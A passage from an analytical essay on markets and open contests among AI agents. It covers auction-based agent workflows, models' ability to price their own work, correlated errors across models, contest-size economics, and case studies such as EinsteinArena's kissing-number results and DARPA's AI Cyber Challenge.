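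As these agents learned to check their own work, separate checkers became less useful to the market. One early success took ten steps, three of them by a checker. A later one took three steps with no checker, although several were available and had declined to act. The evidence is mixed on whether this reflects a trend towards shorter paths, as Qi and colleagues say, because the first success also took only three steps and a late one took ten.

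Even so, the example shows a conflict with Drexler's open agency, which relies on independent reviewers. A market like this keeps a reviewer only if its work raises the final reward enough for other agents to pay for it. If the reward doesn't reflect a harm, no agent will pay another to look for it. Selecting agents by wealth may itself be a way of optimizing for the reward.

### Agents that learn what to bid

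Economy of Minds fixes each agent's bid when the agent enters. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2026) instead gives every agent a small neural network that learns to bid for profit, while the language models stay frozen.

The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wanted to know how much competition such a market needs. A theorem from 2020 shows that sequential auctions can lead to the best overall plan if every agent has a clone to bid against. But clones push the price up to the full value of the work, so the winner makes no profit and has no reason to take part. A lone bidder, by contrast, can offer almost nothing, so the agent before it earns too little to cover its costs.

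Gemp and colleagues tested this on a simulated chain of translators. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02. When each pair of languages had only one agent, the lack of competition pushed prices down to almost nothing. Agents earlier in the chain went bankrupt, which left more bidders without competition, until the market collapsed. When each pair had competing agents whose costs differed slightly, the market recovered and translations took the cheaper route through Spanish. Two of the four bidding methods still did badly with two competitors per pair, but all of them worked with four competitors.

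In these auctions, the winner pays what it bid, so it profits only if it bids less than the right to act is worth to it. If an agent expects to sell its result for 50 cents and spends 2 cents on computing, the right to act is worth 48 cents to it. Bidding 90% of that, or 43.2 cents, would earn it 4.8 cents when it wins. A lower percentage would bring more profit per win but fewer wins. The most successful method, mirror descent, lowers the percentage after a win and raises it after a loss.

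In the main test with language models, competing agents searched four separate databases of made-up news about corporate scandals, and another type of agent wrote the final answer. All of them used the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for a single ReAct agent on the same model and 78.8% for one on the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it closed 82% of the gap between the two. The market's agents had a computing cost 19.7 times lower than that of the single agent on the larger model. Including the assessor, a separate model that helps to run the market, the total cost was 0.102 cents per task instead of 1.06 cents, or 10.4 times lower.

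The assessor makes the market less decentralized than it sounds. Before each auction, it rates every agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next, and the bidding networks in the news market base their bids on this score. The researchers instructed it to rate the writing agent at 0 or 1 while facts are still missing, and to rate the agents that can find them at 8 to 10. So one model, following the researchers' prompt, already does much of the planning. Gemp and colleagues list the central assessor as a limitation.

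The comparison also favours the market because its bidding networks had trained on tasks of the same kind, while the single agents had only written instructions. The market's success depends heavily on the learning method. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the same market succeeded on 40.0% of tasks, fewer than the single small agent.

The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the market answered 85.0% correctly, compared with 84.8% for a single agent using the same small model. The market cost about eight times as much, mostly because of the assessor. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems, agents bid on whether to keep improving a solution or submit it. They scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% when a single model made that decision at a similar cost.

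### Whether agents can price their own work

In both systems, something other than the language model sets the price. In an open market, outsiders would choose their own bids, and many would probably ask their model what to bid. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can assess themselves accurately enough for this to work.

A simple model illustrates why a market might help. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to a sponsor. A cheap agent costs $1 and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time, and their successes are independent. The sponsor's average profit is $4 whether it always uses the cheap agent, always uses the expensive one, or runs both and takes any success. But suppose each agent can predict correctly whether it will succeed at a particular task. The sponsor can then use the cheap agent when it will succeed,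 use the expensive one when only that one will, and otherwise spend nothing. This raises the average profit to $6.90. The extra $2.90 comes entirely from the agents' predictions, so a market of agents that can't make them has no such advantage.

MarketBench measures that knowledge on 93 real software bugs. Six models estimated their chance of fixing each bug and the number of tokens they would use. They fixed between 75% and 81% of the bugs, but their estimates of success varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 92.9% and GPT-5.2's only 63.2%, although both fixed 80.6% of the bugs. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better forecasts than one would get by predicting the average success rate for every bug. The token estimates were worse. Gemini typically estimated about 1,800 tokens and used about 56,000.

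Such errors have a large effect on bids. In the simulated auction, a model loses $2 if it fails, so with a chance of success p and a computing cost c, it breaks even at a price of

(c + 2(1 − p)) / p

Suppose the computing cost is 5 cents. At the average success rate of 80.6%, the right bid is $0.54. Using Gemini's average confidence instead gives a bid of $0.21, and using GPT-5.2's gives $1.24. The simulation drew a random price limit of up to $1 and gave the job to the model if its bid was below the limit. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. GPT-5.2 made a profit of about half a cent per task, but would have made 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which bugs it could fix.

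Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models bid for 50 of these tasks in a working system. The market fixed 29 bugs, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone with the same tools. However, when a task failed in the market, a different model made the second attempt, whereas GPT-5.2 had to retry its own failures. A second run of the same market fixed only 23 bugs, and a version in which one model assigned all the work fixed 27. Results varied too much between identical runs to show which method is better, but they give no sign that bidding beats a central planner. The tools mattered much more, since GPT-5.2 fixed 37 of the same bugs when it could run tests and revise its work.

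Telling the models about their past performance improved their forecasts but barely changed the average profit in the simulated auction. Newer models may predict their own performance better than these six, the latest of which date from the end of 2025. Fradkin and Krishnan also suggest weighting each bid by the accuracy of the agent's past forecasts. This would probably help, but somebody would have to keep the records and choose the weights, and false sellers could try to fake a good record.

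### Haggling over a price

Agents may trade badly even when they know exactly what something is worth to them. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. The experiment uses a double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade happens when two offers meet.

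There were 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. With these limits, supply equals demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades. None of the participants knew this, but the people in Smith's experiment came close to that result within five rounds. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with each of three models. They measured how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, and the share of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieved.

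| Traders | Price error, round 1 | Price error, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, showed a clear trend towards the right price, and its final error was still three times as large as the human one. The agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time, which protects the profit from a trade but makes the trade less likely to happen before the round ends. GPT-5.4 waited the longest, usually until the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had almost closed. In its worst round, it achieved only 36% of the possible gains.

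The agents might have done better with more time, since each round stopped after 300 turns. Their instructions were also to maximize profit, with no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. But these are reasonable instructions for a trading agent, and people reached the right price without being told how. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that the surprising success of the smallest model needs a separate test, because they didn't design the experiment to compare models by size.

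The auction format probably explains part of the problem. In a double auction, an agent can keep waiting for a better price. The sequential auctions of Gemp and colleagues take one bid from each agent and sell to the highest bidder. An agent can still bid badly, but it can't delay the task by haggling.

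## What a large and varied field of entrants adds

In a contest, unlike an auction, the sponsor chooses from finished work and so benefits from the quality of the best entries. That quality rises as the field grows, even if the average entrant gets no better.

### The best of many tries

Suppose the quality of the cakes in the café owner's contest is normally distributed and the bakers work independently. With 10 bakers, the best cake will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. With 100 bakers, it will be 2.51 better, so having ten times as many bakers improves the best cake by less than one standard deviation. Each extra baker adds less because a new cake helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the hundredth cake has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so.

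Bakers who learned from the same cookbook will tend to succeed or fail together. If every two entries have a correlation of r, one can write the quality of entry i as

Xᵢ = √r · Z + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ

where Z is a part that all entries share and Eᵢ belongs to entry i alone. Choosing among the entries can't improve Z, since it is the same for all of them. The sponsor can select only on the individual part, so the gain from a large field shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r).

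| Entrants | Gain at r = 0 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

At a correlation of 0.8, 100 entrants add less than five independent ones would, and 1,000 add less than ten independent ones.

A company can also get many tries from a single model by running it 100 times and keeping the best answer. The case for an open field is that systems built by different people should be less alike than repeated runs of one system. Better entrants can also make up for a smaller field. If entrants' scores have a correlation of 0.8, going from 10 entrants to 100 raises the expected best score by 0.43 standard deviations, the same gain as if each of the original ten scored 0.43 standard deviations higher.

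The calculation assumes that the sponsor can recognize the best entry, and it depends on how common exceptional results are. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) uses the Gumbel distribution, in which exceptional results are more common. Under that distribution, the best of many independent results improves by about 1.8 standard deviations each time the number of tries grows tenfold.

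### How entrants respond to a crowd

Each new entrant also lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which gives them less reason to work hard. Several economists before Terwiesch and Xu therefore recommended small contests, some with only two entrants. Terwiesch and Xu put both effects into one model and found that the best contest size depends on the type of problem.

In a trial-and-error problem, nobody can predict the result of an experiment, so entrants run as many as they think worthwhile and submit the best. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and each experiment costs $1. In the model's equilibrium, each of n entrants runs 1,000 × (n − 1)/n² experiments.

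| Entrants | Experiments each | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 990 |

The total keeps rising as entrants join, so the sponsor should let everyone in. But it can never reach 1,000, because the entrants won't together spend more than the prize. Entrants after the tenth add very little, so a sponsor who wants more searching has to offer more money. This probably describes many contests among AI agents quite well, since their experiments use computing time that somebody has to pay for.

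Other problems, such as designing a logo, depend on the sponsor's taste. Each entrant submits one design without knowing what the sponsor will like, so a larger field gives the sponsor more to choose from, and this benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants. A third type, such as routine engineering, depends on expertise and effort, and a larger field is more likely to include an expert. Terwiesch and Xu conclude that open entry is always best for trial-and-error and taste problems if the sponsor cares only about the best entry. If the sponsor cares about the average entry, open entry is not best for any of the three types.

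*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, by Körpeoğlu and Cho, shows that some highly expert entrants may try harder as the field grows. This corrects Terwiesch and Xu's earlier argument that all entrants reduce their effort, and it strengthens the case for open entry because these experts are the most likely to win.

The best test with people comes from TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 contests on 645 problems. TopCoder divides programmers into rooms that work on the same problem, and room sizes vary partly because some people sign up and don't appear. This variation let the researchers compare larger and smaller rooms on the same problem, after adjusting for skill.

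Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 5 points, from a typical room average of 283. The effect on the best score depended on the problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and had a standard solution method. On these, each additional competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several fields, which had no standard method, each additional competitor raised it by about 2.2 points. One such problem asked for the chance that a basketball team would score, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

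These effects are modest. Going from 15 to 20 competitors would raise the best score on a mixed problem by about 11 points, or 3 to 4%, and lower it on a routine one by 27 points. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results don't show how a room of 500 would do. A large field doesn't discourage AI agents, but their owners may decide that a small chance of winning doesn't justify much computing time.

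### How alike AI systems are

If AI systems make the same mistakes, a large field of entrants may add little to a small one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Accurate models also tended to share their errors, even when different companies had built them, so the entrants a sponsor most wants may also be the most similar.

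Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of these people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain every rejection. But an unusual idea could similarly go untried in a contest if every entrant's model dismisses it.

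*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures something closer to the r in the calculation above than these agreement rates do. It tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics and estimated a correlation of 0.78 between their underlying performances. Much of this correlation arises because some problems are hard for every model. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems, so no method of choosing among the entries could have solved those. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predict.

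Chen's results also show that the benefit of having many models depends heavily on being able to check their answers. On a harder multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models answered 85% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. A contest with a perfect judge could therefore reach 97%, but Chen's routers, programs that choose a model from the question alone, gained almost nothing over always using the best model. The 97% includes some lucky guesses, since 15 models can cover most of the options. When Chen asked a different set of science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

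Recruiting models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on the same claims, reading their judgements from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another way of reading the judgements, that share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The number of shared mistakes also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a partner that is different but weaker may bring no benefit.

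Different models' forecasts also seem to be alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view of the world. The figures for people also come from earlier research on different questions.

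For problems without a right answer, the best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Repeated answers from a single model usually scored above 0.8, so asking a different model added only slightly more variety than asking the same model again. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

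Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. This accounts for a good part of the effect, but the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Newer models also still used the river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors. Neither study collected answers from people, so neither shows how much more varied a human field would be.

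Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Contest entrants choose their own prompts, tools and data, and they have a reason to make unusual choices, because an entrant who submits the same answer as everyone else shares the prize at best. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Raghavan in which a competitor may do better with a language model other than the most accurate one. Most of the studies above gave every model the same instructions, so they probably overstate how alike the entries in a real contest would be. In Economy of Minds, by contrast, the agents shared one base model and differed mainly in their prompts.

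### Combining entries and paying for what each one adds

A sponsor who wants a forecast can't tell which entry is best until the outcome is known, so it usually averages them. Correlation is even more damaging here. Averaging n equally good entries with correlation r reduces the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 forecasters are worth 4.8 independent ones, and at 0.77 they are worth 1.3. The formula fits a panel of nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), whose average correlation of 0.39 made them worth about 2.2 independent judges.

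Since 2024, Metaculus has run regular tournaments for forecasting bots, which must answer without human help. The bots improved during 2024 and 2025 but stayed behind professional human forecasters, according to Spiro. Metaculus compared the professionals with the combined forecast of a team of its best bots, so pooling the bots did not close the gap. On Spiro's own questions, the best model had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of 0.161, while the combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084. The models in that test were given only the question and some background, and all of them are now old, so newer ones may do much better. But if their errors remain highly correlated, adding more bots will help very little, and the improvement will have to come from better ones.

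Numerai, a hedge fund, has built a contest around this problem. It gives entrants disguised stock market data, and they submit predictions and stake money on them in Numerai's own cryptocurrency. The fund combines the predictions, giving more weight to those with more money behind them, and trades on the result. Its documentation describes a score called Meta Model Contribution, which helps determine an entrant's pay:

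1. Numerai measures how closely an entrant's predictions follow the combined forecast.
2. It subtracts the part that the combined forecast already contains.
3. It scores what is left against how the stocks actually performed.

Apart from some scaling, the result is c − ρC, where c is the entry's correlation with the actual returns, C is the combined forecast's correlation with the actual returns, and ρ is the correlation between the entry and the combined forecast. Suppose C is 0.030, which is small but useful on the stock market.

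| | Correlation with returns (c) | Correlation with the combined forecast (ρ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional entry | 0.030 | 0.95 | 0.0015 |
| Unusual entry | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.0110 |

The unusual entry is less accurate but contributes seven times as much. An exact copy of the combined forecast contributes nothing. If many people copy a good new idea and stake money on it, the combined forecast absorbs the idea, and their contributions fall.

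This rewards variety more directly than a prize for the best entry does. It resembles the mixture rule in Deep Funding, except that the market replaces the jury. The method therefore needs outcomes that arrive fairly soon and that entrants can't influence. It would be hard to use for questions such as how much a piece of software is worth to society.

### EinsteinArena

The strongest results from open competition among AI agents come from mathematics. In March 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI opened EinsteinArena, a website where agents compete on unsolved problems. Each problem has a verifier, a program that scores solutions and that agents can run themselves. Agents can also see the best solutions so far and discuss them with one another. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, count 11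 new best results by May 2026.

The most important is on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact answer, but a valid arrangement proves that it is at least that large. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592 in 2022 and to 593 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. Agents on EinsteinArena tried to fit 594 spheres, and several of them contributed to the solution:

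1. An agent called CHRONOS gradually improved early arrangements, but the spheres still overlapped far too much.
2. Gradient found a different kind of arrangement with a total overlap of 0.156. Several agents made small improvements to it.
3. On 8 April, alpha_omega_agents submitted another new arrangement, with an overlap of only 0.0119. The other agents switched to it.
4. KawaiiCorgi replaced the official score with a smoother function that was easier to minimize, which reduced the error to about 10⁻⁵⁰.
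5. It then noticed that certain numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole. Rounding them gave an arrangement that was exactly valid.

Meanwhile, the organizers had to improve the verifier overnight because ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough to check the solution (Together AI, *EinsteinArena*, 2026).

Bianchi and colleagues then had agents build on this result, and the same techniques soon reached 600 spheres. After noticing that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 had 496 points in common, an agent searched a larger family of arrangements and reached 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (September 2026) still listed 604 as the latest figure for 11 dimensions. The open contest therefore raised the record by one, and the organizers' follow-up, which depended on the contest's rounding technique, raised it by ten more. The total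 gain was only partly the work of independent competitors.

An open competition also differs from taking the best of many independent tries, because agents can build on each other's solutions. Once the agents could see the arrangement from alpha_omega_agents, they all worked on it, and the later solutions kept the same 17,088 pairs of spheres in contact. Sharing made the agents more alike but let each start where the last had stopped. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile once an agent has found the right approach, but not if they all settle on a poor one too early. Bianchi and colleagues worry that a public ranking may draw agents towards quick gains and away from slower, more promising ideas.

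The other ten results vary widely. One improved the packing of 21 circles in a rectangle by about five parts in 100 million. The largest improvement was on a problem related to the prime number theorem, where the score rose from 0.921 to 0.995. But the organizers chose that problem partly because people already knew much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's, so beating AlphaEvolve there doesn't by itself set a record.

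A larger field did not always produce the best result. In April, the organizers' own agents held the best result on a problem about overlapping functions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Together AI reports that more than ten other agents had submitted 22 solutions and opened 37 discussions without beating it. SimpleTES, a separate research system that doesn't rely on an open field, later found a slightly better solution.

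### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a contest with more money and more practical aims. In the AI Cyber Challenge, seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in the software so they could score the results. According to DARPA's announcement in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

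The total of 54 includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, so it measures the whole field's results, not just the winner's. This kind of task suits a large field because the sponsor can keep every flaw that anyone finds instead of choosing one entry. The finalists relied on language models from the same few companies, but combined them in different ways with fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash) and other established tools. Entrants that share a base model can therefore still differ in useful ways, although the sharing raises the separate question of who controls the field.

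DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, which is cheap compared with paying a security expert. If this is the cost of running one system, running all seven would cost about $1,060 per task, and some of that would pay for finding the same flaws again. Whether running all seven is worth the cost depends on how many flaws the best system would have found with seven times its budget, which the contest did not test.

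### What a single model produced

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

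No open field of agents has produced anything close to this. EinsteinArena's agents had 15 problems, a public ranking and a place to share ideas, and they improved on 11 earlier results. OpenAI's model made progress on more than 30 times as many problems without competing against other agents. This fits the earlier calculation that a moderately better entrant can be worth as much as a much larger field, and the gap between these models was probably much more than moderate.

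The comparison is not a fair test of competition, because the problems were different and a fair test would need equal budgets. OpenAI also benefited from many tries, which it spread over 4,000 problems, getting results on about 9%. A varied field might solve some of the rest, especially if outsiders brought methods that the model tends to overlook. But the entrants on EinsteinArena could use only the models available to them, and an open competition can't include the strongest model if its owner keeps it private.

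## Duplicated effort and what it costs

When 100 entrants compete for one prize, 99 of them do work that earns nothing. The sponsor may hardly notice, because the losers pay for that work themselves, but a fair comparison with a single strong system has to count everything the entrants spend.

### What entrants spend to win a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of a contest in 1980. It works like a raffle in which effort buys the tickets, so an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. If the prize is V, entrant i spends xᵢ and all the entrants together spend X, then entrant i can expect a profit of

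V · xᵢ/X − xᵢ

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by about (X − xᵢ)/X². The entrant keeps spending until this extra chance is worth exactly a dollar:

V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1

If n equal entrants all spend the same amount, X is n times xᵢ, and the equation gives

xᵢ = V(n − 1)/n²

In *The theory of contests*, a survey of this research, Corchón proves that this is the only equilibrium for equal entrants, meaning the only situation in which none of them would gain by changing its own spending. The results for a $1,000 prize are as follows.

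| Entrants | Each spends | Together they spend | Share of the prize | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | 50% | $250 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | 90% | $10 |
| 100 | $9.90 | $990 | 99% | $0.10 |

The formula is the same one that gave the number of experiments in Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error contests.

In the model, cheaper AI labour doesn't reduce this spending. If the price of computing halves, each entrant buys twice as much and spends the same amount, so the sponsor gets more work for the same prize.

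Cheap labour also attracts more entrants. In the model, people enter until the expected profit, V/n², is no higher than what they could earn elsewhere. If a programmer could earn $10 elsewhere in the same time, ten will enter for a $1,000 prize. If an AI agent could earn only 10 cents elsewhere, 100 will enter.

Entrants spend less in total when luck has more influence on who wins, or when some can do the work for less money than others. Suppose work that costs one entrant $1 costs its only rival $4. By Corchón's formulas, the lower-cost entrant has an 80% chance of winning and each spends $160, for a total of $320 instead of the $500 that two equal entrants would spend. An unequal contest therefore wastes less, but it is also closer to having one dominant entrant.

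### When the spending is wasted

Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value, such as lobbying for a monopoly, from contests that produce something useful, such as research. A government that cared about the public would stop the lobbying but might subsidize the research. In the café owner's contest, the bakers' $900 gets her a better cake if they spend it on testing recipes, but nothing if they spend it on charming the judges.

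Research contests can waste effort when several entrants solve the same problem. Suppose ten entrants work on a task, and each has an independent 30% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But on average three succeed, when the sponsor needed only one. If the entrants share a base model and tend to fail on the same tasks, the chance of at least one success falls, while the average number of successes stays at three.

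A single planner could instead make one attempt, check it, and try again only if it failed. With a limit of ten attempts, it would also succeed 97% of the time but would need only 3.2 attempts on average. The contest therefore uses about three times as much work to get the same success rate. It finishes sooner, which may justify the extra work if the task is to repair a security flaw that attackers already know about. Comparing the extra solutions also has some value if the sponsor can't easily tell whether an answer is right.

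Entrants have no reason to stop joining when another attempt would cost more than it adds. Suppose a solution is worth $1,000 to the sponsor, who pays that much to one successful entrant chosen at random. Each attempt costs $50 and has an independent 30% chance of success. The sixth entrant raises the chance of getting a solution by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50 and just covers its cost. Any further entrant costs more than it adds. But with six entrants, each can expect to win $147, so more will join until there are 19. The last 13 cost $650 and add only $117 in value. Most of their expected winnings come from reducing the other entrants' chances of winning.

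### The case for small contests

Patent races have the same problem. Suppose one company would make a discovery in 12 months, and a rival spends enough to make it in 11. The rival gets the whole patent, even though the public has the discovery only one month sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) modelled such races and found that free entry leads companies to invest too much in total.

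Large prize contests also discourage effort. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, studied sponsors who offer a fixed prize for the best innovation because they can't observe how hard researchers work or have a court verify the results. He concluded that free entry is not optimal because each researcher does less as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that a sponsor does best to admit only two contestants.

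Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) show in *Search Contests* that part of this argument is mistaken because Taylor left out a term when he calculated how entrants respond to more competition. In their model, each try costs a fixed amount and produces a result of random quality. An entrant decides after each try whether to submit or continue, and the best submission wins.

If entrants can try as often as they like, the case for two entrants holds. Each entrant submits the first result that falls within the top Nc/W of all possible results, where N is the number of entrants, c the cost of a try and W the prize. With a $1,000 prize and $1 tries, this rule gives the following figures. The last column shows how often a new try would beat the winning entry.

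| Entrants | Each submits a result in the top | Tries each, on average | Tries in total | New tries that would beat the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 500 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 |

The total is fixed, but a larger field gets slightly less from it because more entrants finish with good results that lose. A single searcher that reliably followed instructions could hold out for a result in the top 0.1%, which would take 1,000 tries on average. Only one new try in 2,000 would beat that result. Duplication is a real but limited loss in this model, since even a very large field does about as well as a single searcher with half the budget.

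The answer changes if a deadline or a rule limits the number of tries. Suppose each entrant gets at most two, and each costs 1% of the prize. By Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equation, an entrant with one rival skips the second try if its first result is in the top 10%. With ten entrants, it skips the second try only if its first result is in the top 4%, because a less exceptional result is unlikely to win. The added competition makes it try harder, an effect Taylor missed. With 50 entrants, the threshold loosens to the top 5%, because the small chance of winning starts to discourage further tries. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also show that the sponsor should admit more than two entrants when tries are limited and exceptional results are common enough.

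Other work supports larger fields. Korpeoglu (2015) found in a dissertation that open entry is best when the quality of entries varies enough, or when the sponsor can use many of them. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better, in line with Körpeoğlu and Cho's argument about experts.

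### When an entrant is a copy of a program

The limited-entry results don't transfer easily to AI agents. In these models an entrant is someone who decides how much to spend, so a company that runs 500 copies of its agent is still one entrant, with 500 tries. Limiting the contest to two companies would put the tries in the table under two owners without changing their number.

Small contests also avoid repeating the work needed to enter, such as the weeks a human team spends understanding the problem. The owner of an AI agent does this work once and can then start another copy for almost nothing, so keeping the contest small saves much less. However, every model above assumes that tries are independent, which isn't true of copies of one program. If 100 owners all run the same AI model with similar instructions, the sponsor gets the costs of a large field but only the variety of a small one,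 so excluding 98 of them would save a lot and lose little.

Limiting entry to two agents may reduce waste, but it also defeats much of the purpose of an open competition. Somebody has to choose the two, and auctioning the places favours owners who already have money. For a sponsor who wants to avoid a single dominant system, some duplicated work is probably worth accepting.

### Letting entrants see each other's work

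A sponsor can also try to reduce duplication by publishing entries while the contest is running. The best evidence on this comes from Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder for a two-week contest to write a program that compares and labels genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School. They divided these people at random into three groups of similar skill:

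- In the closed group, people could see everyone's scores but not their code.
- In the open group, anyone could read the full code of every submission as soon as it arrived.
- The mixed group followed the closed rule for a week and then the open one.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, the five best entries received all of it. In the open group, the five best entries received half, and the other half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

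| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted something | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort. Participants in the open group reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. If the 60% who answered this question were typical, the open group got a much better result in about half the hours (330 compared with 650). Nearly everyone who submitted in the open group had read other people's code, on average 34 submissions each. Their scores rose together, close to the best so far, while scores in the closed group went up and down independently.

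The open group also explored less. Three experts classified the submissions by which of ten basic techniques they combined, and found that the open group tried 19 combinations while the closed group tried 27. The open group concentrated on approaches that turned out to have high potential. This worked because the early leaders had chosen a good approach. On a problem where the obvious approach fails, the same behaviour could leave the whole group stuck.

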